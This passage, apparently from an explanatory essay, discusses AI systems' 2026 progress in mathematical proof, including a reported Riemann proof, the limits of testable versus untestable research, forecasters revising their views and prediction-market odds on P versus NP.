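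The best systems in October's First Proof test were better at proving theorems than at writing them up, which is some evidence that AI's skills are uneven even within mathematics. Lean can check a proof, but no program can reliably test whether an explanation will help a reader. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said after the company's August results that its Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics.

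None of this refutes Yudkowsky's claim, because it covers only work that has a definite test. The disagreement is over whether AI research is that kind of work. Parts of it clearly are, such as making a program run faster, which can be measured directly. Other parts are slower to test, and the results are less certain. Lean can reject a bad proof in minutes, but a new training method may need weeks of expensive computing to evaluate, and a better benchmark score may not mean a better model. The proof is evidence for rapid progress on the testable parts, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

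### Who changed their forecasts

Some people had revised their views before November. Daniel Litt, long one of the best-known sceptics about AI and frontier mathematics, conceded a major bet about what AI could do. He wrote that models still seemed unable to do some kinds of high-quality research, but that he expected this to change before long.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) changed his mind about using language models to predict political and social events. In 2025 he had thought they might be the wrong tool, partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. By August 2026 he thought their solutions to open mathematical problems had answered that objection. He also had direct evidence, since an AI system was leading a Metaculus tournament and AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that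 makes such systems, but the leaderboard is public. The results show skill outside mathematics, though in a field where events eventually show who was right.

Forecasts changed most sharply after the Riemann proof. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on technology and finance, noted that the odds on real-money markets of somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5 percent to more than 50 percent in about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5 percent had been too low. He also thought the market's 16 percent odds of a verified solution in the 37 days left in 2026 were too high, and its odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

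Traders had just seen the Riemann proof and the proofs that VP and VNP differ, so a large revision was reasonable. But they had no new evidence that anyone was close to solving P versus NP itself. Those who still expect a long wait say the problem needs new methods, as the pessimists of 2025 said of the Millennium problems in general. Their case is stronger this time because of the proven limits on known methods.
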